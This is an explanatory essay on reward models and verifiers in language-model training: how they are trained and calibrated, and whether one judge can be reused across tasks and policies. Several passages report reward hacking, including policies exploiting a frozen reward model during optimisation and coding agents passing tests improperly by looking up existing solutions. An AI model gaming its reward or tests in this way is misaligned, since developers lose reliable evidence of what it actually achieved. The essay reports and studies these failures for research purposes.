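# Reward models as general-purpose judges: the case for and against reusing one verifier across many applications

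## Reward models, verifiers and what changes when one is reused

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score or a preference. AI developers use it in place of a judgement they can't practically collect every time, such as whether a user would find an answer helpful or whether an expert would accept a proof. The system that produces the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model behind it.

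"Verifier" is a near-synonym for "reward model". In the narrow sense, a verifier is a reward model or computer program that judges correctness, but people use the term loosely. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, gives "verifier" and "evaluator" as other names for a reward model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses "verifier" for both models that return scores and language models that return yes-or-no verdicts.

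A reward model represents the objective separately from the system that pursues it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it, and lists as an advantage that developers could later plug a more capable agent into the same setup. Because the objective is separate, a developer might also apply the same reward model to other tasks and policies instead of building another. Whether that works depends on where the scores come from and how the new application differs from the old one.

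### How a scalar reward model learns from preference pairs

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each of which contains two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. People supply many of the labels, but a program that checks answers or another language model can also supply them. The developer adds a small layer to an existing language model to turn its internal state at the end of the response into a single number, the score.

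No label in the data states what that number should be. The bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams from their match results. With x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two responses and r for the score, the predicted probability that y₁ wins is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

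where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the model scores one response 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the label matches that ranking and 1.31 if it doesn't, and a mismatch makes the correction to the score difference nearly three times as strong. Pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin barely change the model.

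Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in scores matter, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73%. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the loss does not fix how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every response about cookery without changing the loss. When one reward model is reused across tasks, a score of 1.2 on a recipe and a score of 1.2 on a proof therefore need not mean equal quality.

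Lambert distinguishes this standard type from outcome and process reward models. An outcome reward model learns from single responses labeled right or wrong and predicts whether a response will end in a correct answer. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also train a value function, which looks similar but predicts the current policy's future reward. Its targets shift whenever the policy changes, so it is poorly suited to reuse elsewhere.

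### Written verdicts, reference answers and executable checks

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning, instead of returning only a number. Some developers train a model for this purpose, while others prompt an ordinary chat model, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. A typical prompt contains the user's question, two answers, and instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and to end with a code showing whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie.

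A training algorithm still needs a number, and *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, covers three of the ways to get one. The developer can ask the model whether a response is good and use the log-probability it assigns to "YES". The model can also write a whole number from 1 to 10, with 5 as the default if three attempts produce no readable score. Or it can rank four shuffled responses, with 4 points for the best and 1 for the worst. A response's score then depends on the other three, so a mediocre answer earns 4 points if the others are bad.

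Some verifiers receive the correct answer along with the response. The verifier in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) takes a prompt, a response and a reference answer, and returns either a binary score of 0 or 1 or a probability between them. Recognising that "0.5" matches "one half" takes much less knowledge than solving the problem, but somebody must already have the answer.

An executable check needs no trained model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes two such checks in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For some mathematics problems, the policy must put its final answer in a box so that a rule can compare it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek favours these checks wherever they apply because they resist manipulation, but a strict rule can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

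Developers often combine these types. In one stage of training its Qwen3 models, Alibaba's Qwen team used rules, a prompted language model with reference answers, and a scalar reward model trained on human preferences. That stage covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Developers want a general-purpose reward model, one meant to judge many kinds of task without retraining, mostly for tasks that neither rules nor reference answers can score, such as essays, advice, open-ended research and conversation.

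### What the scores are used for

Reward models have four main uses, which differ in how strongly they select for the reward model's mistakes. For instance, a policy might produce, once in every hundred responses, a flawed answer that the reward model rates above any sound one.

**Evaluation** involves the least search. A developer scores the outputs of finished systems to compare them, as *DualEval* (2026) does with language models. The policy produced those outputs without regard to the score, so the flawed answer appears about 1% of the time and distorts the average only slightly. Using the same score to pick the best of many versions of a model reintroduces some search.

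**Data filtering** keeps the responses that score well and discards the others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form, rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the best become training data. A larger pool or a stricter cut-off selects more strongly for high scores. A single cut-off for a whole dataset may keep every recipe and throw out sound proofs, because score levels can differ between kinds of task. One reward model may be used for both filtering and reinforcement learning. *APTER* (2026), a method for training on expert-written criteria, lets developers use the same scores to select training examples and as rewards.

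**Best-of-N** draws N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. In the imagined case, it returns a flawed answer whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. That probability is 15% for N = 16, 63% for N = 100 and 92% for N = 256. The reward model is no worse than it was under evaluation, where the same flaw caused a 1% error rate.

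**Reinforcement learning** goes further because it changes the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert says such training runs for thousands or millions of batches. A flaw that first appears in one response in a hundred can become common. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point, which slows the spread of such flaws. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

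### Accuracy and calibration

The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Malik and colleagues mostly test whether the model scores one good response above three worse ones, where guessing yields 25%, so accuracies on the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

Accuracy looks only at order. Multiply every score by ten and the pair above becomes 12 and 2. The accuracy is the same, but the predicted preference jumps from 73% to more than 99.99%. Calibration is the measure that registers the difference: among all pairs for which a model predicts 73%, the labels should agree about 73% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that report their own uncertainty, uses the standard summary, expected calibration error. It sorts n predictions into bins and averages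 the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |observed frequency in Bₘ − average prediction in Bₘ|.

If a model is 73% confident on each of 100 pairs and the labels agree with it on 60, the gap is 13 points. If it is 95% confident on another 100 pairs and the labels agree on 93, the gap is 2 points. The error across all 200 pairs is the average of the two gaps, 7.5 points. A developer can often reduce this error without retraining the model. *WildReward* (2026), for instance, fits two numbers a and b on held-out pairs and uses σ(a × score difference + b) as the model's confidence.

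A reward model should also give similar scores to equally good answers. Malik and colleagues test this with prompts such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where "red" and "green" are both right. They credit a reward model for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for keeping the score gap between correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect ones.

Which measure matters depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N only requires it to order the top responses correctly. Reinforcement learning is also affected by the size of the gaps between scores, and therefore by reward variance, which is how widely the reward model spreads its scores over the responses a given policy is likely to produce. Accuracy and calibration are both averages over a particular set of pairs, so they can change with the pairs even when the reward model stays the same.

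### Reuse, and the four things that can change

Reuse, in the strict sense, means applying a reward model to a new task or a new policy without changing its weights, the numbers in the network that training sets. The instructions may change, and so may the rubric, the written criteria that a developer gives the reward model along with the response. Fine-tuning the model on examples from the new task is not reuse, because it produces a different reward model. The two-number correction in *WildReward* is compatible with reuse because it changes only how the output is interpreted.

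Some well-known arrangements fall outside this definition because they don't use a frozen reward model, one whose weights stay fixed during use. Leike and colleagues had the user give feedback while the agent trained, so their reward model kept learning. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped scalar reward models and had the policy itself act as a generative reward model, using reinforcement learning to jointly improve how it responds and how it judges.

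Four things can differ between the application a reward model was built for and the one that inherits it.

- **The prompts.** A reward model trained on everyday chat may have to score legal drafting. This is prompt shift.
- **The policy producing the responses.** Another model writes at other lengths, in other formats, and makes other errors. This is response shift.
- **The strength of optimisation.** A developer may move from best-of-4 to a long reinforcement learning run with the same prompts and the same starting policy.
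- **The standard of what counts as good.** One application may want short answers and another thorough ones.

Stronger optimisation, like response shift, exposes the reward model to unfamiliar responses. However, the search selects these responses for their high scores, and high-scoring responses include ones that the reward model overrates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the exploitation of a reward model as a kind of distribution shift, in which optimisation reaches regions that the preference data hardly constrain.

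Changing the prompts, the policy or the strength of optimisation doesn't change how a given response should be scored. Let g(x, y) be the score that the intended judgement would give to response y on prompt x. New prompts introduce new values of x, and a new policy or stronger optimisation introduces new values of y, but g stays the same. If 17 is the correct answer to a sum, it is correct whichever model wrote it and however many drafts the developer discarded. A reward model that matched g everywhere would therefore stay accurate under all three changes. When a real reward model fails under them, its scores are wrong, and broader data or a more capable model could in principle correct them.

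When the standard changes, g itself changes. Suppose a question about a drug dose has two candidate responses, a one-line answer and a page of careful qualifications. The one-line answer may be better for a pharmacists' reference tool and the page better for a public health site, so the correct label flips even though the prompt and responses are identical. A reward model that receives only the prompt and response must rank the two the same way for both applications, so it is wrong for one of them. If two equally weighted applications disagree on a share d of pairs, such a model's average accuracy across them cannot exceed 1 − d/2. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the limit is 90%, regardless of how much training data is added.

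*TPO* (2026) proposes a training method meant to withstand such shifts, and its benchmark tests changes to the prompts separately from changes to the scoring criterion. One test replaces at most one word of a prompt with a synonym. Another raises the mixing coefficient for two emotion scores from 0.2 to 0.8, which moves the criterion from fear toward anger.

One escape is to make the standard part of the input. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the score under a rubric as

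r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ × s(cₖ, x, y),

where s is the score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is that criterion's importance. Let the criteria be completeness and brevity. The page earns 1 and 0, the line 0.5 and 1. With importances of 0.8 and 0.2 the page wins by 0.8 to 0.6, and with the two importances swapped the line wins by 0.9 to 0.2. The reward model's weights never moved. The cap no longer applies, because the model now receives different inputs for the two clients. What it needs instead is the skill to apply criteria it may never have met in training, and somebody has to write those criteria down.

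A new policy does change the right answer for some process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. That chance depends on the model finishing the solution, and a stronger model is more likely to succeed from the same promising start. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that these reward models tend to overrate weaker policies because they give the same estimate for every policy, even though the true chance differs.

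In practice, these changes rarely happen one at a time. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) defines preference domains that differ in their prompts, response styles and annotation protocol, and a different protocol may well involve a different standard. A fall in accuracy on a new dataset could therefore mean that the reward model made more mistakes or that the annotators applied a different standard. One way to find out is to have the new annotators label some of the old pairs. If they reverse the old labels much more often than annotators usually disagree, the standard has changed.

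## Arguments for a single reward model across applications

Developers have five main reasons to prefer one reward model to many. Sharing a model spreads the cost of building it. Checking work is often easier than doing it. Language models learn much of their judgement in pretraining, before any task-specific training. A description of what people want need not depend on the policy being trained to satisfy it. Finally, auditing one model is easier than auditing many. Some of these reasons support building a general-purpose reward model but not reusing any particular one over the long term.

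### The cost of labels and training

The economic argument assumes that a reward model is expensive to build and cheap to reuse. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about $2,260 for expert annotation of a test set of 640 long research documents, or roughly $3.50 each. At that rate, a training set of 100,000 documents would cost about $350,000, and a company that needed a separate set for each of fifty applications would pay more than $17 million. Short chat responses should cost less to label, but the total would still grow with the number of applications.

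Let B be the cost of building a reward model and T the cost of testing it on one application. Separate models for n applications cost n(B + T). A shared model costs B + nT, because the developer must still test it on each application. Sharing therefore saves (n − 1)B, and is worthwhile only if this exceeds what the developer loses through less accurate scores.

The cost of building a new reward model is also falling. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its generative reward model needed only a small, diverse set of human annotations, and a developer who prompts an existing language model to act as the judge needs no preference labels. As this cost falls, developers should give up less accuracy to avoid building a new model.

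### Where checking is easier than producing

Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. One of their examples is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. This can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests the same problem with reward models built on Pythia-1B, a small language model. Some of them learned to recognise valid trips without learning to produce them. If a reward model can be weaker than the policy it judges, a developer may be able to keep using it after switching to a stronger policy.

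How much easier it is to verify an answer than to produce one depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that if a question has exactly one correct answer, a system that can produce it can also verify a candidate by comparing it with its own answer. A system that can only verify would have to try candidates one by one to find the answer. When many answers are correct, producing one becomes easier because any of them will do, but a verifier must still judge every borderline case. Leike and colleagues add yes-or-no questions as an exception because there is so little to produce, though verifying is again easier if the user also wants an explanation.

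Checking is easier when the verifier has something to check against. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, language models judged whether a long chain of reasoning ended in the correct answer. They averaged 55% accuracy without a reference answer and 82% with one. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of checking 120 tasks in which an AI system had operated ordinary software. A purpose-written program agreed with human annotators on 113 of them and a language-model judge on 95, although both used the same checklist. The program could inspect the application's state, while the judge worked from screenshots. In both cases somebody had prepared an answer or a program for the particular task, so the results are a reason to write more references and tests but offer little support for sharing one learned model.

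Mathematics problems without reference answers offer better support. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models wrote solutions to very difficult problems and then judged their own steps. According to human annotations, the share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had written correctly. The two shares would be equal for a model that approved every step, so these models must have rejected more faulty steps than sound ones.

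In software, verifying a solution may be becoming harder than producing one. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that this is already true of the complex solutions coding agents produce. Tests cover only part of what a user wants, and an agent can pass them improperly. In about 4% of the training attempts the team reviewed, the agent looked up an existing solution. These attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. After the team filtered out poor tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour, the share of benchmark problems it solved improperly fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves, which is a direct objection to keeping one verifier for several generations of models.

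The difficulty with long documents is different, because nobody can reduce their quality to one answer. Chen and colleagues describe a response of about 12,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that covered a chemistry program in great detail but gave only a few sentences to the user's question. The language-model judge gave it 9.26 and the human annotators gave it 5.87. Rubrics raised average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but only from 42% to 48% on another, more realistic set. On medical reviews, the judges did no better than guessing. Applying a rubric also takes skill. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds substantial noise even in leading models' verdicts on detailed criteria for research and coding.

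Taste is a less hopeless case than it might seem. Chen and colleagues' judges agreed with human preferences on only 58% of pairs of creative texts, but Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found that a model can pick out its own better stories. They define the gap between checking and producing as

gap = E[Q(x, y selected from N)] − E[Q(x, y)],

where Q is the quality of response y to prompt x and E is the average over prompts and responses. The first term is the quality of the response that a model selects from N of its own, and the second is the quality of a single attempt. They had Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters compare every pair among N stories and select the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, which served as the measure of quality, favoured the selected stories from N = 2 onwards. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the bigger model.

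They then trained the smaller model using its own judgements. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, so the improvement did not appear only in GPT-5.2's evaluations. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model throughout, but the researchers kept adding criteria to its rubric. With a fixed rubric, progress levelled off early and the model reached a 57.5% win rate on their fiction benchmark, compared with 73.9% with the growing rubric. One method scored stories individually and the other scored them in pairs, so the added criteria may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a developer can sometimes keep a judge's weights and change only its instructions.

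*The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models can verify facts better than they can produce them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts during training.

Even if checking is easier than writing in every domain, one model may not be able to do all the checking. Spotting a gap in a proof and noticing that a report ignored the user's question could be separate skills.

### Judgement learned in pretraining

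According to the argument from pretraining, a language model acquires most of what it needs for judging from its pretraining text, and later training on preferences mainly determines which qualities it reports. One model could then judge tasks for which nobody has collected preferences.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on judging long research reports, a task for which none had specific training. The models ranked the reports in 331 sets of two to four. The best general language model averaged 79%, while the best scalar reward model averaged 64%. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites earlier work showing that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. As NVIDIA trained its own generative reward model, the model's accuracy rose on two public benchmarks and an internal test set.

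Liu and colleagues' comparison has two weaknesses. First, language models with rubrics produced the original labels, and human reviewers removed only the cases where they completely disagreed. One of the labelling models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, ranked first. Second, the general models were mostly far larger than the scalar ones. A generative judge with 7 billion parameters averaged 36%, below all but one of the scalar reward models, so writing out a verdict is no advantage by itself.

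General ability is also an unreliable guide to how well a model judges, so a developer can't choose a judge by its reputation on other tasks. In Chen and colleagues' tests without rubrics or references, GPT-5.2 averaged 46%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 55%. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering lowered its average across all conditions from 58% to 53%. These results don't refute the idea that judgement comes from pretraining.

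If the argument is right, it also weakens the case for keeping a particular reward model. One built on a newer base model would judge better, so a developer would do well to replace the old one. Pretraining is therefore a stronger reason to use one reward model across many tasks than to keep using it for a long time.

### Separating the objective from the policy

A reward model that has captured what people want should remain useful after the policy it was trained with is replaced. This argument builds on Leike and colleagues' separation of the objective from the policy. They give a simple proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories (complete records of actions and observations) in which an agent behaves as its user intends. A function that gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far is in H will lead an optimal agent to behave as intended,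 and this function does not refer to any particular agent.

The proof shows only that the function exists. A reward model must also have the capacity to represent it and enough data to learn it. Leike and colleagues add that the reward model must be accurate "off-policy", on states the agent has never visited, which matters especially for reuse because a new policy normally visits new states. Without that accuracy, the reward model can't steer the agent towards good behaviour or away from bad behaviour that it hasn't yet tried. Leike and colleagues consider a shift to new states more serious for the reward model than for the policy, because fine-tuning can sometimes repair a policy as long as the reward model still works.

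Two of their other observations count against a clean separation between reward model and policy. People tend to adjust their feedback to the agent's current level. A teacher may praise a beginner for a half-finished solution, and a reward model trained on that praise would over-reward an expert for the same work. Developers may also have to tailor the reward to an agent's weaknesses, for instance by penalising it for coming near a danger that a more reliable agent could safely approach. In either case, the reward model partly reflects the old policy. Leike and colleagues also reproduce a result from Atari games in which a new agent learned to exploit a frozen reward model.

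### Training on chat rewards and on checked mathematics

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests how widely the benefits of one reward model spread. It uses an existing 8-billion-parameter model, Skywork-Reward-V2, without modification to train several policies. It also varies the prompts and the reward separately, whereas other comparisons between preference-based training and training on checkable answers usually change both together.

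The main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not been trained as an assistant. Each run used the same learning algorithm, about 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of training. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly in science and engineering) or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from the reward model, which had no reference answer, or from a verifier that compared the final answer with a known one. The verifier was a rule for mathematics and a small language model for web questions.

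| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
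| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All scores are percentages. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model.

Training on chat prompts with the reward model scored 79.2% on MATH500, close to the 79.8% from training on mathematics problems with checked answers, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. Chat training trailed on AIME, which has harder problems. Transfer from mathematics to chat was much weaker. Training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, less than half the score that chat training reached.

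The pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter policy. Chat training scored 81.0% on MATH500 and 63.6% on AlpacaEval, while training on checked mathematics scored 82.4% and 35.6%. A second judge gave lower chat scores but ranked the two methods in the same order. Chat training also produced longer answers, but it still led 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. Two smaller reward models gave similar results, but both came from the same family and had learned from the same preference data, so the results are weak evidence about reward models with a different origin.

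An improvement in mathematics doesn't prove that the reward model can judge mathematics, because a reward can improve skills it can't assess. Training on checked mathematics raised HumanEval scores by 24.4 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming and the rule couldn't judge code. Chat training raised them by 23.8 points. Both kinds of training may mainly have drawn out abilities that the base model already had.

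Two further results support the same conclusion. About 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise the MATH500 score to 76.4%, while chat quality kept improving with more data. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, chat training raised the MATH500 score only from 43.6% to 47.2%, and training on checked mathematics raised it to 46.8%. But the gains were not just from tidier formatting, because chat training also cut the share of MATH500 answers with reasoning errors from 26.6% to 20.0%.

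The runs on mathematics prompts test the reward model more directly, because it had to score answers without knowing the solution. Its results came within a point of the rule's on MATH500 and within two on AIME. One frozen reward model therefore worked for two kinds of task and three policies, at least with short answers and short training runs. Yin and colleagues did not test extended reasoning or long agentic tasks, and 60 rounds give a policy limited opportunity to find a reward model's flaws.

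### Auditing one model instead of fifty

Leike and colleagues observe that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for, and can tell whether a fault lies in the reward model or the policy. If a developer used one reward model instead of fifty, auditors would have only one to understand. The developer could also concentrate the testing budget on that model, and a correction would reach every application at once.

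This assumes that what auditors learn in one application holds in the others. Chen and colleagues' results on answer order suggest that it may not. They showed each pair of texts to a judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted how often the judge's preference changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's preference changed on 62% of creative-writing pairs and 46% of medical-review pairs. GLM-5.1's changed on 18% and 33%, so an auditor who had tested it only on creative writing would have underestimated the rate on medical reviews by almost half. The number of tests therefore grows with the number of applications, even if they all share one model. Sharing a model still saves auditors from repeating work common to all the applications, such as inspecting the training data.

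Retraining a shared reward model to correct its scores for legal drafting may disturb its scores for medical advice, so the developer has to repeat every application's tests before releasing the retrained model. With separate models, both the correction and any damage are confined to one application. An error that auditors miss in a shared model also affects every application that uses it.

### What laboratories report using

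Laboratories' technical reports mostly describe using rules, tests and answer checkers for tasks with checkable results, and a broad reward model for the rest. For example, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used a task-specific verifier for each checkable prompt. For all other prompts, it used one generative reward model, fine-tuned from the developers' own language model, to compare each response with a fixed reference response. NVIDIA similarly trained Nemotron 3 Nano on human preferences with one generative reward model built on Qwen3-235B. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a reward model with the same base model and a similar recipe to train a different policy.

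NVIDIA also reports reusing a reward model across policies. To create chat data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it sampled several responses from GLM-5, another company's model, and used the existing Nemotron-GenRM to select the best. Filtering data is a less demanding test of a reward model than reinforcement learning.

Elsewhere the trend is towards more specialised rewards. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a system for training agents in which each task supplies its own reward logic as a separate service. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models, each with prompts and rewards for its own domain, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes four kinds of reward for coding alone: tests for general programming, rubrics and a judge that operates a browser for web interfaces, feedback from users, and an autonomous evaluator for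 long projects.

NVIDIA's experience helps explain this. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on all its checkable tasks at once gave stable gains, while training on one kind caused severe losses on other benchmarks. NVIDIA kept this joint stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but as the number of tasks grew, each contributed too few examples to a batch, so it added more than ten specialist teachers and had the final model learn from all of them. Like DeepSeek, NVIDIA combined the domains in the policy and kept the rewards separate.

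The reports seldom compare these arrangements with a single shared reward model, so they show what laboratories found workable, not necessarily what works best. Yin and colleagues ran a small comparison. They trained on an even mix of mathematics and chat, scoring the mathematics with either the rule or the shared reward model. On MATH500, the rule gave 81.0%, while the reward model gave 78.6% in one run and 80.6% in a repeat with a different seed, so the rule's advantage was barely larger than the variation between runs. On AlpacaEval, the shared reward model did better in both runs, with 54.0% and 52.5% against 46.5% for the rule.

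## How general-purpose reward models are built and how they perform

The reward model that Yin and colleagues reused was an ordinary scalar one, which had learned a standard from its preference data and applied it to every response, whatever the task. Developers who want a general-purpose reward model usually try to make the standard change with the prompt. The model may write its own criteria or receive them in its instructions, or it may be given a correct answer or an example of the behaviour the developer wants. Another approach keeps the standard in the weights but trains the model using several specialist reward models. Each design requires something different from a new application, and some applications can't provide it.

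### Criteria that the reward model writes for itself

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model. Given a prompt and any number of responses, it writes a few new principles for judging responses to that prompt, critiques the responses against those principles, and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The same format works for rating one answer, comparing two or ranking a longer list.

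Principles help only if they are good. On difficult chat comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, Google's Gemma-2-27B picked the better response 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with a filtered set written by GPT-4o. The researchers had kept only the principles that led to correct verdicts, so 68.0% is a guide to how much good criteria could add, and a developer without labels should expect a smaller gain. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles.

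DeepSeek-GRM starts from the base version of the same Gemma model. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on sample critiques, after discarding those that reached the wrong verdict and those on questions that were too easy. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. When comparing responses, the model earned 1 if it gave the best one the highest score outright and −1 otherwise. They did not grade the principles directly, so the model learned to write whatever principles led to the verdicts in its preference data. It writes new principles for each prompt, but they still reflect the preferences in the training labels, so a client with an unusual standard would have to state it.

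One critique is a noisy measurement, so the developer samples several and adds up the scores. If S(i, j) is the score that critique j gives to response i, the total after k critiques is

S*(i) = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k).

Suppose three critiques give one response scores of 7, 8 and 6, and another 7, 7 and 5. The first critique alone would produce a tie, but the totals are 21 and 19. The researchers shuffle the responses before each critique so that any bias toward the first response shown tends to average out. They also trained a second, scalar model to predict whether a critique has reached the right verdict. The filtered version of the vote counts only the half of the critiques that this model rates highest.

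| Model | Critiques | Average of four test sets (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 1, without random sampling | 69.9 | 86.0 |
| 27B | 1, sampled | 67.9 | 85.2 |
| 27B | 8 | 70.6 | 87.7 |
| 27B | 8, filtered | 72.0 | 89.8 |
| 27B | 32 | 71.0 | 88.5 |
| 27B | 32, filtered | 72.8 | 90.4 |
| 671B | 1, without random sampling | – | 88.4 |

With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter model matched the 671-billion-parameter version, and with 8 filtered votes it did better. But the researchers lacked the computing power to train the larger model fully, so they gave it no reinforcement learning and only 50,000 sample critiques. The smaller model doesn't necessarily take less computation to run, either. The larger one is built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so eight critiques from the smaller model take nearly six times as much arithmetic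 as one critique of the same length from the larger model.

Voting reduces random error, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. On pairs where one answer is demonstrably correct, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy was 59.8% with a single critique and 60.4% with 32 votes. On the programming pairs, it stayed at chance, with 50.1% and 49.9%. A scalar reward model that the researchers built on the same base, with as much of the same data as its format allowed, scored 66.7% on the whole set and 68.8% on programming. But the scalar model was much worse at identifying the most harmless of several responses, succeeding only 33.6% of the time, against 57.0% for DeepSeek-GRM.

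This design requires the least from a new application, which needs to provide only a prompt and a response. However, writing the critiques takes time. The evidence is also limited to ranking existing responses, because Liu and colleagues left the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work. Adding the correct answer to the input may be another remedy for the model's weakness on checkable questions. In one of their additional tests, this raised accuracy on those pairs from 59.8% to 91.6%.

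### Comparison with a correct answer

A verifier that is given the correct answer can be small. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters, called General-Verifier. It receives the question, the reference answer and the short final answer extracted from the policy's response, but not the policy's reasoning. It reasons briefly about whether the two answers are equivalent and ends with "true" or "false".

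The design is general because equivalence means much the same thing in every subject. In one example, the question asks for the work done in pushing a box. The reference answer is 4.9 J and the policy answers 4.9 N·m, which is the same quantity. A rule-based checker rejects the policy's answer, but General-Verifier accepts it. The researchers trained the verifier on answers and verdicts they had generated with Google's Gemini 2.0 models while assembling about 230,000 questions in mathematics, science, finance and other fields.

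Ma and colleagues tested both verifiers on a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. General-Verifier accepted 78.7% of them and the rule-based checker 22.2%. A verifier that approved everything would score 100%, because the sample contains no answers that Gemini had rejected. The test therefore measures only how often a verifier misses correct answers, and not how often it accepts wrong ones, which may be the greater danger in reinforcement learning.

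The effect on training was modest. After 120 steps, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with General-Verifier scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad examination benchmark, compared with 58.1% for one trained with the rule. On a set of mathematics benchmarks, the difference was 0.4 points. A policy can evidently still learn from a rule that misses many correct answers. However, the policy trained with the rule stopped improving at about step 60 while the other continued to improve, so a longer run might have widened the gap.

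*Crossing the Reward Bridge* describes a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained to imitate the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times larger. The 160,000 training examples came from a policy in the middle of reinforcement learning, so they included the changing styles and untidy formats that a verifier has to judge when it's used for training. A fixed collection of polished answers would have lacked these.

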